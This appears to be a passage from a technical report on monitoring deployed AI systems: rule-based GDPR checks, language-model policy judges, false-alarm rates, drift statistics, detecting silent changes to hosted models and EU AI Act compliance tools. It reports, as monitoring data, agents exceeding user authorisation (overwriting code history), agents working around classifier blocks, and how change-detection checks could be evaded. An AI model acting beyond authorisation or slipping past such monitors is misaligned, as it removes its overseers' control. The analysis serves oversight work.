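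A rule that looks complete can omit part of the law. Under the GDPR, people may withdraw consent at any time, but C-Trace's consent rule, as written, checks only for an earlier consent. If a customer opts in on Monday and opts out on Wednesday, the rule would still allow a marketing email on Friday. Arfelt and colleagues' version would catch that email because it requires that the person has not withdrawn consent since giving it, unless the organisation claims another legal ground. Kahani and colleagues also wrote C-Trace's rules in two other languages, and all the versions gave the same verdicts on hundreds of test records, but this check could not reveal the omission if every version shared it.

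Arfelt and colleagues tested their rules on a real log from a Danish foundation that awards grants. It contained 12,151 events from 587 applications. MonPoly found 17 violations, including eight withdrawn applications that the foundation never deleted and seven bank account numbers that it received before it had approved the grant. (The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation was not breaking that law.)

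Before running the check, the researchers had to give each type of log entry a legal meaning. They treated "application received" as consent because applicants had to tick a consent box before they could submit the form. This assumes that a compulsory tick is free enough to count as consent, which is a legal question the monitor does not test. Similarly, the monitor can verify that an organisation claimed a legal ground for using data, but not that the claim would hold up in court.

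These decisions also need revisiting when the law changes. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that it had agreed its position on simplifying EU data-protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations continue.

### Language models that apply written policies

Many company policies exist only as prose. A language model can read such a policy and judge whether a conversation or action breaks it. This avoids having to translate the policy into logic but introduces a different kind of error.

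*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name every rule that a conversation broke, and no others. It used 1,000 conversations, each paired with policies at three levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

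Naming the exact set is a severe test. The easiest policies had about 16 rules, so a model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in about 52% of cases. Newer models may do better, and invented concepts are harder than most company policies. The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is more worrying for legal use, since statutes contain many exceptions. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked facts that ruled it out. On simpler rules, they sometimes treated a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied as its own view.

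Specialised models had the same problem. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, designed to apply user-written policies, found the exact set in 38.6% of the easiest cases and 2.0% of those at the middle level. When the researchers gave it one rule at a time and organised the relevant context for it, the middle-level figure rose to 42.3%. General content filters also transfer poorly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, caught 85% of violations in one curated set but only 54% of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, with a false alarm rate of about 10% in both tests.

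The wording of a policy can matter as much as the choice of model. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,643 invented actions by programming agents. Most were "decision models", which return a probability for each question and write no text. With one-sentence rules, the eight leading models detected 85% to 90% of hazards. Their false-positive rate was 1.2% to 2.7% per rule, but they checked 23 rules for every action, so they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

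Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule improved hazard detection and reduced interruptions of harmless actions. One model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. On a later set of new scenarios, it detected 95.6% of hazards and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions. All the actions were synthetic. Beno's company sells a tool of this kind.

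The examples helped because they spelled out boundaries that the labelling models had used but the short rules omitted. A compliance team can also use examples to clarify a legal rule, as long as someone with authority decides the borderline cases first.

### Why most alarms can be false

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that checks the actions of the company's programming agent. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

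The effect of a 0.4% false-positive rate depends on how common violations are. The table applies Anthropic's two rates to 100,000 actions, using assumed numbers of violations.

| Violations among 100,000 actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 41,500 | 8,500 | 200 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
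| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

If one action in 1,000 is a violation, five out of six alarms are false. Catching every violation would raise the share of alarms that are real from 17% to only 20%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.04% would raise that share to 67%.

This effect often doesn't show up in test sets because they contain far more violations than real traffic does. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), for example, reports accuracy on a balanced set of 59,997 cases, which resembles the first row of the table. A company buying a classifier should ask for its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and estimate how often violations occur in the company's own work.

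Even a monitor with low error rates can produce many false alarms to review. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that, in production, its system wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly allows less than 2% of bad ones. At 1%, 100,000 legitimate requests would produce 1,000 false alarms. The figure for bad requests is harder to verify because an operator can count only the misses it discovers.

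How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on what happens next. Anthropic's system gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. If a compliance officer instead spent ten minutes on each alarm, 400 false alarms would take about 67 hours.

Most of the missed violations that Anthropic examined involved consent, which was also where the verdicts of C-Trace's rules and the model judge differed most. The classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had authorised it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed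 its drawbacks.

Human approval can be much less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, the rejection rate was about 5%. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing at risk, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, the result suggests that deployers should be wary of counting approval clicks as evidence of human oversight. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

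## Statistical monitoring for drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or performance. Run-time monitors can miss it because they check one action or one session at a time, and some faults show only in averages over thousands of decisions. A loan-scoring program, for example, can pass every run-time check and still get worse over months. Providers look for drift by comparing statistics from recent use with those from a reference dataset, usually the test data or data from the first weeks after release.

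### What can shift

The table uses the bank's scoring program, where the correct answer is whether the borrower repays.

| What shifts | Example | Can the bank see it before it knows who repaid? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An advertising campaign brings in many students. | Yes |
| Relation between inputs and correct answers | Rents rise, and people on the same income default more often. | No |
| Outputs | The program recommends approval for 55% of applicants instead of 70%. | Yes, but not the reason |
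| Users | Loan officers start using the program for small-business loans. | Only if the log records the type of loan |
| The model | The supplier updates the language model that reads bank statements. | Yes, by sending it the same test inputs regularly |

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) defines covariate drift as a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and concept drift as a change in how the correct answer depends on those inputs. A change in the overall share of defaults is a prior probability shift. A bank can detect this shift only partly without knowing the outcomes.

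Covariate drift is the easiest kind of drift to measure and is often harmless. If a program scores students as accurately as other applicants, it doesn't become less accurate when more students apply. Concept drift does more damage because the program's rules no longer match reality, even if the applicants look the same as before.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. Card fraud becomes known days or weeks later, when customers report it. In medicine the delay can be months or years. Regulated firms also need time to validate software changes, so six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

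To measure what a bank can detect during this period, Solozobov took a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, added artificial drift and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect measures, such as shifts in the inputs and scores, detected every case in which the inputs changed, but missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. A better statistic would not have helped, because the data looked identical before and after the change. Fraudsters can exploit this by changing their methods while making their transactions look ordinary.

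Some tools estimate a program's accuracy from its own confidence. If the program gives each of 100 borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, about 90 should repay, so the tool puts the accuracy of those approvals at 90%. The estimate is sound only while the program's probabilities match actual repayment rates. According to Solozobov, they stop matching under concept drift, and the tool then usually overestimates performance when the bank most needs a correct figure.

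Other outcomes are never observed. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and an employer never learns how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. If the bank's scoring program becomes too strict, the default rate among approved borrowers may fall, which looks like an improvement. The bank could approve a small random sample of the people the program would refuse and see how many repay, but it would bear the extra defaults. Few employers would hire a random sample of rejected candidates for the same purpose, but they could have recruiters reread a sample of rejected applications.

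### The population stability index

The most common drift statistic in finance is the population stability index (PSI). It divides a variable such as income into groups and compares each group's share in the two periods:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is group j's share in the reference period, pⱼ is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means the sum over all groups. Suppose the shares of low, middle and high earners among applicants change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

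| Income group | Reference share | Current share | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × ln(0.8) | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 × ln(1) | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | 0.063 |

Both a rise and a fall in a group's share add to the total, and identical distributions give zero.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation of the result: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. By that rule, 0.063 indicates no substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2 instead, so a value of 0.22 would count as a significant change rather than a small one.

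A bigger weakness is that these limits don't account for the amount of data. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) describes a correction that Yurdakul and Naranjo published in 2021. If nothing has changed and the samples are reasonably large, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the numbers of applicants in the two periods and r is the number of groups. The bank can use this distribution to calculate how often chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.063 or more with three groups.

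| Applicants in each period | PSI × nm/(n + m) | Probability if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 21% |
| 200 | 6.3 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | Less than one in a million |

With 100 applicants per period, the bank should ignore the result, but with 1,000 it can be nearly certain that the mix of applicants has changed. The usual rule would dismiss the value in both cases. The rule can also raise false alarms. With ten income groups and 100 applicants per period, the formula implies an average PSI of about 0.18 even when the population is completely stable.

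Small groups can also distort the index. A group that grows from 0.1% to 2% of applicants adds 0.057, almost as much as the whole change in the table above. If a group is empty in one period but not in the other, the index becomes infinite, so analysts have to merge groups or use another measure. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) discusses an alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) but reacts less strongly to shifts.

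The bank can use statistical calibration to determine whether a change is real, but not whether it matters. With a million applicants per period, almost any difference will be statistically significant, including differences that affect nobody's loan.

### A distribution test without a formula

A permutation test does not require knowing how a statistic behaves by chance. Suppose the program gave four applicants in January scores of 61, 63, 66 and 70, and four in June scores of 52, 55, 57 and 60. The averages are 65 and 56, a difference of nine points. If the month made no difference, the labels "January" and "June" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the eight scores into two groups of four would be equally likely.

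There are 70 such divisions. Only two of them, the real one and the same one with the labels swapped, produce a difference of nine points or more. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, is therefore 2/70, or about 3%. With larger samples, a computer tries several thousand random divisions instead of all of them. The procedure works for almost any statistic, including a difference in error rates or in the wording of a language model's answers.

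### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

A test at the 1% level raises a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing has changed, which is acceptable for a single test. But a bank that tests 50 independent metrics every day runs 18,250 tests a year and would expect about 183 false alarms, with at least one on 39% of days. In practice, metrics such as income and loan size tend to move together. This doesn't change the expected yearly total, but it concentrates the alarms on fewer days, and several alarms on the same day can look like convincing evidence of drift.

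The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of metrics. Testing each metric at 0.02% reduces false alarms to about four a year, but the bank will miss more of the smaller real changes. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring* proposes a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the day's p-values and limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

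Neither remedy deals with a second problem. When a bank keeps adding new outcomes to the same sample and tests again each time, every test is another chance for random variation to trigger a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with data whose true average never changed, using an ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate held when they tested once, but when they tested repeatedly as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

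### A test that permits continuous checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a sequential test, meaning one designed for repeated looks at growing data. It also asks a more useful question than whether anything has changed, namely whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. For the bank it would work like this:

1. Before release, the bank tests the program on 1,000 past loans and finds 10% errors. Since 1,000 loans give only an estimate, it adds a margin, which was about 2.5 percentage points in one of the researchers' simulations. The upper bound on the original error rate is then 12.5%.
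2. The bank decides that an increase of five points would be serious. The alarm line is therefore 17.5%.
3. Each time it learns the outcome of a loan, the bank updates a lower bound on the error rate in use.
4. It raises an alarm when that lower bound passes 17.5%.

An observed error rate of 20% would trigger the alarm over 10,000 loans but not over 100, because the lower bound for 100 loans would be far below 17.5%.

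The lower bound has to hold at all times, not just on one chosen date. One way to construct such a bound is to treat the data as a series of bets. A hypothetical gambler bets, at fair odds, against the claim that the error rate is below a certain value. If the claim is true, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the initial stake is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach that amount, the bank can reject the claim with at most a 5% risk of error. The bank can therefore check daily or hourly and still keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm within the chosen limit.

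In tests on images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and slightly shifted or distorted the rest. An input monitor would have flagged all these changes, but only the slight shifts and distortions, which look the least harmful to a person, consistently pushed the error rate past the tolerance.

The method has three limits for a bank. It needs outcomes, so it can't start until loans begin to mature. Its guarantee assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful for loans to workers at the same failing factory. And the version that allows for gradual drift tracks the average error since release, which responds slowly to later deterioration. If the program made 10% errors on its first 10,000 loans and 30% after that, the average would pass 17.5% only after another 6,000 loans. Starting a fresh test at regular intervals shortens the delay,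 but the guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms, because some false alarms will occur over a long enough period.

Newer work tries to speed up detection or explain the alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this method as its benchmark and aims to detect shifts sooner with the same false-alarm guarantee. *WATCH* (2025) runs one sequential test on the inputs alone and another on the relation between inputs and answers, which helps analysts tell an extreme input shift from concept drift.

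### Fairness statistics that move by chance

A selection ratio monitored over time can also fall below a threshold by chance. Suppose an employer's CV-screening program shortlists exactly 20% of applicants from each of two groups in the long run, and 200 people from each group apply every month. In one month, it might shortlist 33 people from group A and 43 from group B. The ratio is then 0.77, which fails a four-fifths threshold even though the program has not treated the groups differently.

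The probability follows from a normal approximation. Group A's ratio falls below 0.8 when its observed rate minus 0.8 times group B's rate is negative. This difference has a mean of 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.036, so it is negative about 13% of the time. If the monitor tests whichever group has the lower rate, the probability roughly doubles to 27%. Over 12 independent months, the probability of at least one false alarm is then 98%.

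Larger samples help, but a real difference can still escape notice.

| Applicants in each group | True rates, A and B | Probability that A's observed ratio is below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% and 20% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 20% and 20% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 15% and 20% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 15% and 20% | 82% |

In the third row the true ratio is 0.75, which fails the threshold, yet the program would pass in 38% of months. An employer who looks at only one month's result could therefore clear a biased program or flag a neutral one. Flagging a neutral program can also cause harm, because the provider may respond by lowering the standard for group A and create a real difference where none existed.

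With 200 applicants per group and observed rates of 20% in both, the 95% interval for the ratio of the rates is roughly 0.68 to 1.48, which is too wide to support a firm conclusion. Pooling six months of data narrows the interval, but if the program changed last week, the older results will mask the effect. Smaller subgroups, such as older women, have wider intervals.

### Changes in hosted language models

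Changes to a hosted language model can be hard to notice even for the supplier, as two episodes at Anthropic show.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that made some of its models' answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model when it began on 5 August. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic began to correct it on 4 September. The company's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults' symptoms differed across platforms, which made them look like random variation.

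In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes caused the problem, while the model's weights and API stayed the same. The changes included lowering the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March. On 16 April Anthropic also added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the agent's code worse, and withdrew it four days later. Anthropic writes that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the faults.

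In both cases, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. User complaints are therefore useful monitoring data, though noisy. The second case also shows that recording the model version is not enough, because settings and instructions can change an agent's behaviour while the version stays the same.

Outsiders can now check cheaply whether a hosted model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in return. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of several possible tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests because servers process requests in changing batches and on different hardware. The method therefore collects repeated answers from two periods, averages each token's log-probability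 within each period, and applies a permutation test to the differences.

The evaluation used 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The method separated changed from unchanged models somewhat better than repeatedly giving the model an algebra test, and much better than comparing samples of its text. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the two alternatives. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method performed poorly on a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

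Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. At over 4,500 checks a day, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 45 false alarms daily. They set a far stricter limit of 12 standard deviations above the model's usual variation and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had contacted four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The true number of changes is therefore unknown, and some of the 37 may reflect new hardware or software rather than a new model.

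*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. Only 23% of the hosted models the researchers could reach returned log-probabilities. B3IT searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest randomness setting, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a tied prompt it varies between the two. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

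A single tied prompt is weak evidence because, if the tie is even, three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is about 1 in 1,000, so the researchers combine several. They monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, which a customer relying on the old name alone would not have known.

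Suppliers could evade these checks by recognising the test prompts and answering them from the old model. *You've Changed* (2025), which presents a method for detecting altered models from samples of their text, notes that the method cannot establish why an application's behaviour changed. When the CV-screening company detects a change, it should therefore rerun its own tests on a fixed set of job applications and consider separately whether the change has legal consequences.

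### Agents that may drift without an update

An agent's behaviour could also shift while its model, settings and instructions stay the same, because it keeps adding to a history that shapes its next actions. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) suggests that groups of agents can drift in three ways: they gradually depart from the original task, coordinate less well, or develop unintended habits. An example of the last is a compliance agent that starts storing its working notes in the conversation and slowly fills the space it needs for the task.

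Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures, including the similarity of answers to equivalent questions, the choice and order of tools, agreement between agents, and how often people intervene. It uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline and signals drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

Rath reports that task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and that the first detectable drift appears after a median of 73 interactions. All of these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and don't show how often deployed agents drift. Some of the results are also partly circular. For example, Rath reports that drifting systems need three times as much human intervention, but the rate of intervention is one of the 12 measures that define drift.

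The index is still a useful list of things to log. The simulation also points to a gap in testing, since tests with fewer than 50 interactions cannot reveal a fault that develops over hundreds. A deployer can check for such a fault by giving a long-running agent and a freshly started one the same tasks and comparing the results.

### Evidence from practice

Drift statistics are easier to find than evidence that they predict failures in deployed systems. In medicine, *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) examines this connection for an index called MMC+. Reference data are stable by definition, so they contain no examples of drift from which to learn an alarm threshold. The study therefore set the threshold at 10 in advance, then compared it with thresholds chosen in hindsight and checked it against the model's performance. When MMC+ was above 10, the model's ability to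 rank patients correctly was much less likely to stay within three standard deviations of its usual level. This ties the threshold to performance, which the rules of thumb for the PSI do not do, though only for the models and data in the study.

Evidence from lending and payments is harder to check because the data belong to the companies. Solozobov describes PRODEM, a system that predicts a monthly decline in card-fraud detection from measures available before the outcomes are known. PRODEM shows that such predictions are feasible, but it uses Mastercard's private data, and a monthly estimate is too slow for a fraud team's daily decisions.

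The most detailed official account of these difficulties is NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The problems it lists under "functionality" (whether a system still works as intended) include detecting drift, obtaining correct answers to compare with, and setting baselines and thresholds. Workshop participants disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" On compliance, they were more concerned with what to monitor than with how.

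Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are plentiful. Drift monitoring is particularly at risk because a provider can collect plenty of input statistics within days of release but may wait years for the outcomes that matter. The report records what practitioners find difficult and does not measure how often monitoring fails. It focuses on generative AI, but the same problems appear in the work on credit and fraud.

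### Drift alarms and breaches of the law

A drift alarm does not prove a breach. Suppose the bank's campaign raises the share of applicants under 25 from 10% to 30%. The PSI for these two age groups is 0.27, above even the higher of the usual limits. But the provider's instructions cover young borrowers, the test data included many of them, and later repayments show that the program is as accurate and as fair as the provider declared. The alarm is correct, because the applicants have changed, but the program still meets its requirements.

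A breach can also occur without any drift. Suppose the CV-screening program learned from past hiring decisions to rank people with career breaks lower, which mostly affects mothers, and nothing about the jobs justifies this. The program has done this since its first day, so the unlawful bias is already in the baseline. Each month's scores therefore match those of the reference month, and the PSI stays near zero. The shortlist also agrees with the recruiters' choices as often as ever, because the recruiters have the same prejudice.

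## Questionnaires and language models that assess compliance

Run-time monitors and drift statistics measure behaviour, but someone else has to decide what the measurements mean in law. Automated assessors, which are questionnaire tools or language models, take information about an AI system and return a legal opinion, such as "high-risk" or "probably complies with Article 10". Their main users are companies and developers with little legal knowledge. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Future of Life Institute's tool alone had 344,000 visits in May 2026.

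### Four kinds of assessor

A branching questionnaire chooses each question based on the previous answers. If the CV-screening company says it develops recruitment software, the tool follows the branch for Annex III, classifies the program as high-risk and lists some of the company's duties. A fixed questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, which usually allow only yes or no answers. A chatbot accepts a description in the user's own words and may answer follow-up questions. An artefact analyser, for example COMPL-AI, examines material from the system itself, such as its documentation or benchmark results.

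The person filling in a compliance questionnaire is unlikely to know all the answers when the product contains other firms' data and models. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the questions among the firms. The provider fills in a card about the whole project, and each supplier fills in a card about its own dataset or model. The cards are structured files, so a program can apply if-then rules to the whole set and immediately predict whether the product complies. A developer could swap one dataset's card for another's and see whether the prediction changes.

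The method depends on suppliers filling in the cards truthfully, because the rules would accept a false declaration from a supplier such as the job board that sold applications it had no right to sell. The researchers left it to future work to verify what suppliers enter and to measure how accurate the predictions are.

### Twelve public tools

Tao and colleagues searched for compliance checkers as a software developer might, using Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots. They found 45 and inspected them in September 2025. They kept 12 that were publicly accessible, performed an actual assessment, had a sizeable audience and used the final text of the Act. One of the 12 comes from the European Commission. Two researchers then recorded which of 18 articles each tool covered.

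| Kind | Number of tools | Prohibited practices and high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | All six | None |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Both | One, except for Article 15 |
| Chatbot | 2 | Both | Both |
| Artefact analyser | 2 | Neither | Both, but one omits Article 12 |

Ten tools cover classification, but only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15. Classification suits a questionnaire because it depends mostly on facts the provider knows, such as the program's purpose. A provider's "yes" is much weaker evidence when the question is whether its training data are representative.

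The standard for coverage was also low. COMPL-AI counts as covering Article 14 although it has no benchmark for human oversight, and the chatbots score well partly because they can mention almost any article on request. The 18 articles did not include Article 17 or Article 72, so the study does not show whether any of the tools cover quality management or post-market monitoring.

To examine the results users receive, the researchers ran six scenarios through each of the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The scenarios were emotion recognition at work (prohibited), CV screening (high-risk), a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research.

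On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge, a word such as "may" that weakens a statement or makes it conditional. The figure was 83% for the Commission's tool and 49% for the CV-screening scenario. It is between 13% and 23% in collections of scientific writing, but there is more reason to hedge in legal advice. The researchers counted hedges by matching words against a list of 213, a method that cannot distinguish an evasive "may" from one that the law requires. As a better standard, they suggest that a report should state its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplies it.

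The reports also gave few practical steps. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "need", 168 did not tell the user what to do, and most of these restated a legal duty. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the user's role, although a provider and a deployer have different duties.

Tao and colleagues found no check on users' answers in any of the 12 tools, so misunderstanding a question can produce a wrong result. The questions can also misstate the law. One questionnaire classifies all "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, but the Act's ban covers its use by law enforcement in public places. A private company that identifies its staff by their faces at the office door would have to answer falsely to avoid being classified as prohibited.

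The chatbots had a different weakness in that they could classify the same system inconsistently. With the same prompt, a custom version of ChatGPT classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on the newer GPT-5. A company could therefore get a different classification for an unchanged product because OpenAI had replaced the underlying model. In another test, a chatbot changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The objection was right, but a provider that wants a milder classification could try the same tactic with a bad argument.

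The study did not measure how often the tools reach the right legal result, because it did not set a definitive answer for every case. It shows that most of the tools only classify AI systems. The CV-screening company can learn from a "high-risk" label which requirements apply, but it still has to find out whether it meets them.

### AIReg-Bench: comparing models with lawyers

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested that harder task. They asked whether language models judge technical documentation as people with legal training do. Companies rarely publish such documentation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini invent it in three steps:

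1. The model described fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring.
2. For each system, it devised ways to breach one of five articles (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15) that were realistic but not obvious.
3. It wrote an excerpt of documentation that matched the plan without stating whether the system complied.

This produced 120 excerpts. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. Six annotators, ranging from a law student to qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Each excerpt received scores from three of them, and the median served as the reference. Ten language models scored the same excerpts and were given the text of the relevant article. The table shows five of the models.

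| Model | Weighted kappa | Same as the median | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten, was within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts.

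Weighted kappa compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores for each document) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Identical scores give 1, and scores that agree no better than chance give about 0. Because the differences are squared, an error of three points counts nine times as much as an error of one.

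A model can have a high kappa and still be consistently biased. Suppose the lawyers' scores for five documents are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4, and a model's are 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5. Every difference is one point, so the average squared difference is 1. Pairing each of the lawyers' scores with each of the model's gives 25 pairs, with an average squared difference of 4.68. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/4.68, or 0.79, which is slightly better than GPT-4o's result even though this model is too lenient every time.

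The real results show the same problem. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same kappa, but GPT-4o's errors were mostly too lenient, while Claude Sonnet 4's were more often too strict. An undeserved low score takes up some of a lawyer's time, but an undeserved high score is more dangerous because it may mean that nobody looks at the document again. A company choosing a model for this work should check how often it scores too high before considering its kappa.

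Instructions to be stricter are only a partial remedy. An instruction to be "harsh but fair" reduced GPT-4o's average excess from 0.46 points to 0.13, but also reduced its kappa from 0.775 to 0.722. Withholding the text of the article reduced kappa more, to 0.654. A tool should therefore receive the current text of the law with every request, especially since the 2026 amendments.

### Disagreement among the lawyers

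The researchers measured agreement among the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two people. Alpha was 0.651, which they describe as moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Part of the disagreement reflects how strict individual annotators were. One scored well below the others on average and another well above, and without these two, alpha rises to 0.786.

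Three annotators gave one excerpt about credit scoring and risk management scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also gave 5 counted as exactly right, even though one annotator had found compliance very unlikely. A company would want to know about that disagreement before signing a declaration of conformity.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the lawyers' median score (0.863) is not comparable to the lawyers' agreement with each other (0.651), because the median of three scores is steadier than any single person's score. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 60 excerpts. They took one annotator at a time and checked whether the model or that annotator came closer to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as the annotator in 91% of comparisons and qualified as a substitute for each of the three annotators. GPT-5 and Grok 4 qualified for two of the three,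 and the other seven models for none. Gemini 2.5 Pro could plausibly replace one of three readers on this narrow task, although three people are a small sample of the legal profession.

### Invented documents and real systems

One excerpt describes a fictional traffic-safety system trained mainly on data from wealthy city-centre districts. The excerpt discloses that outlying areas contain about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and that the model predicted 17% less risk there on average. The annotators scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3 for data governance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3 for similar reasons.

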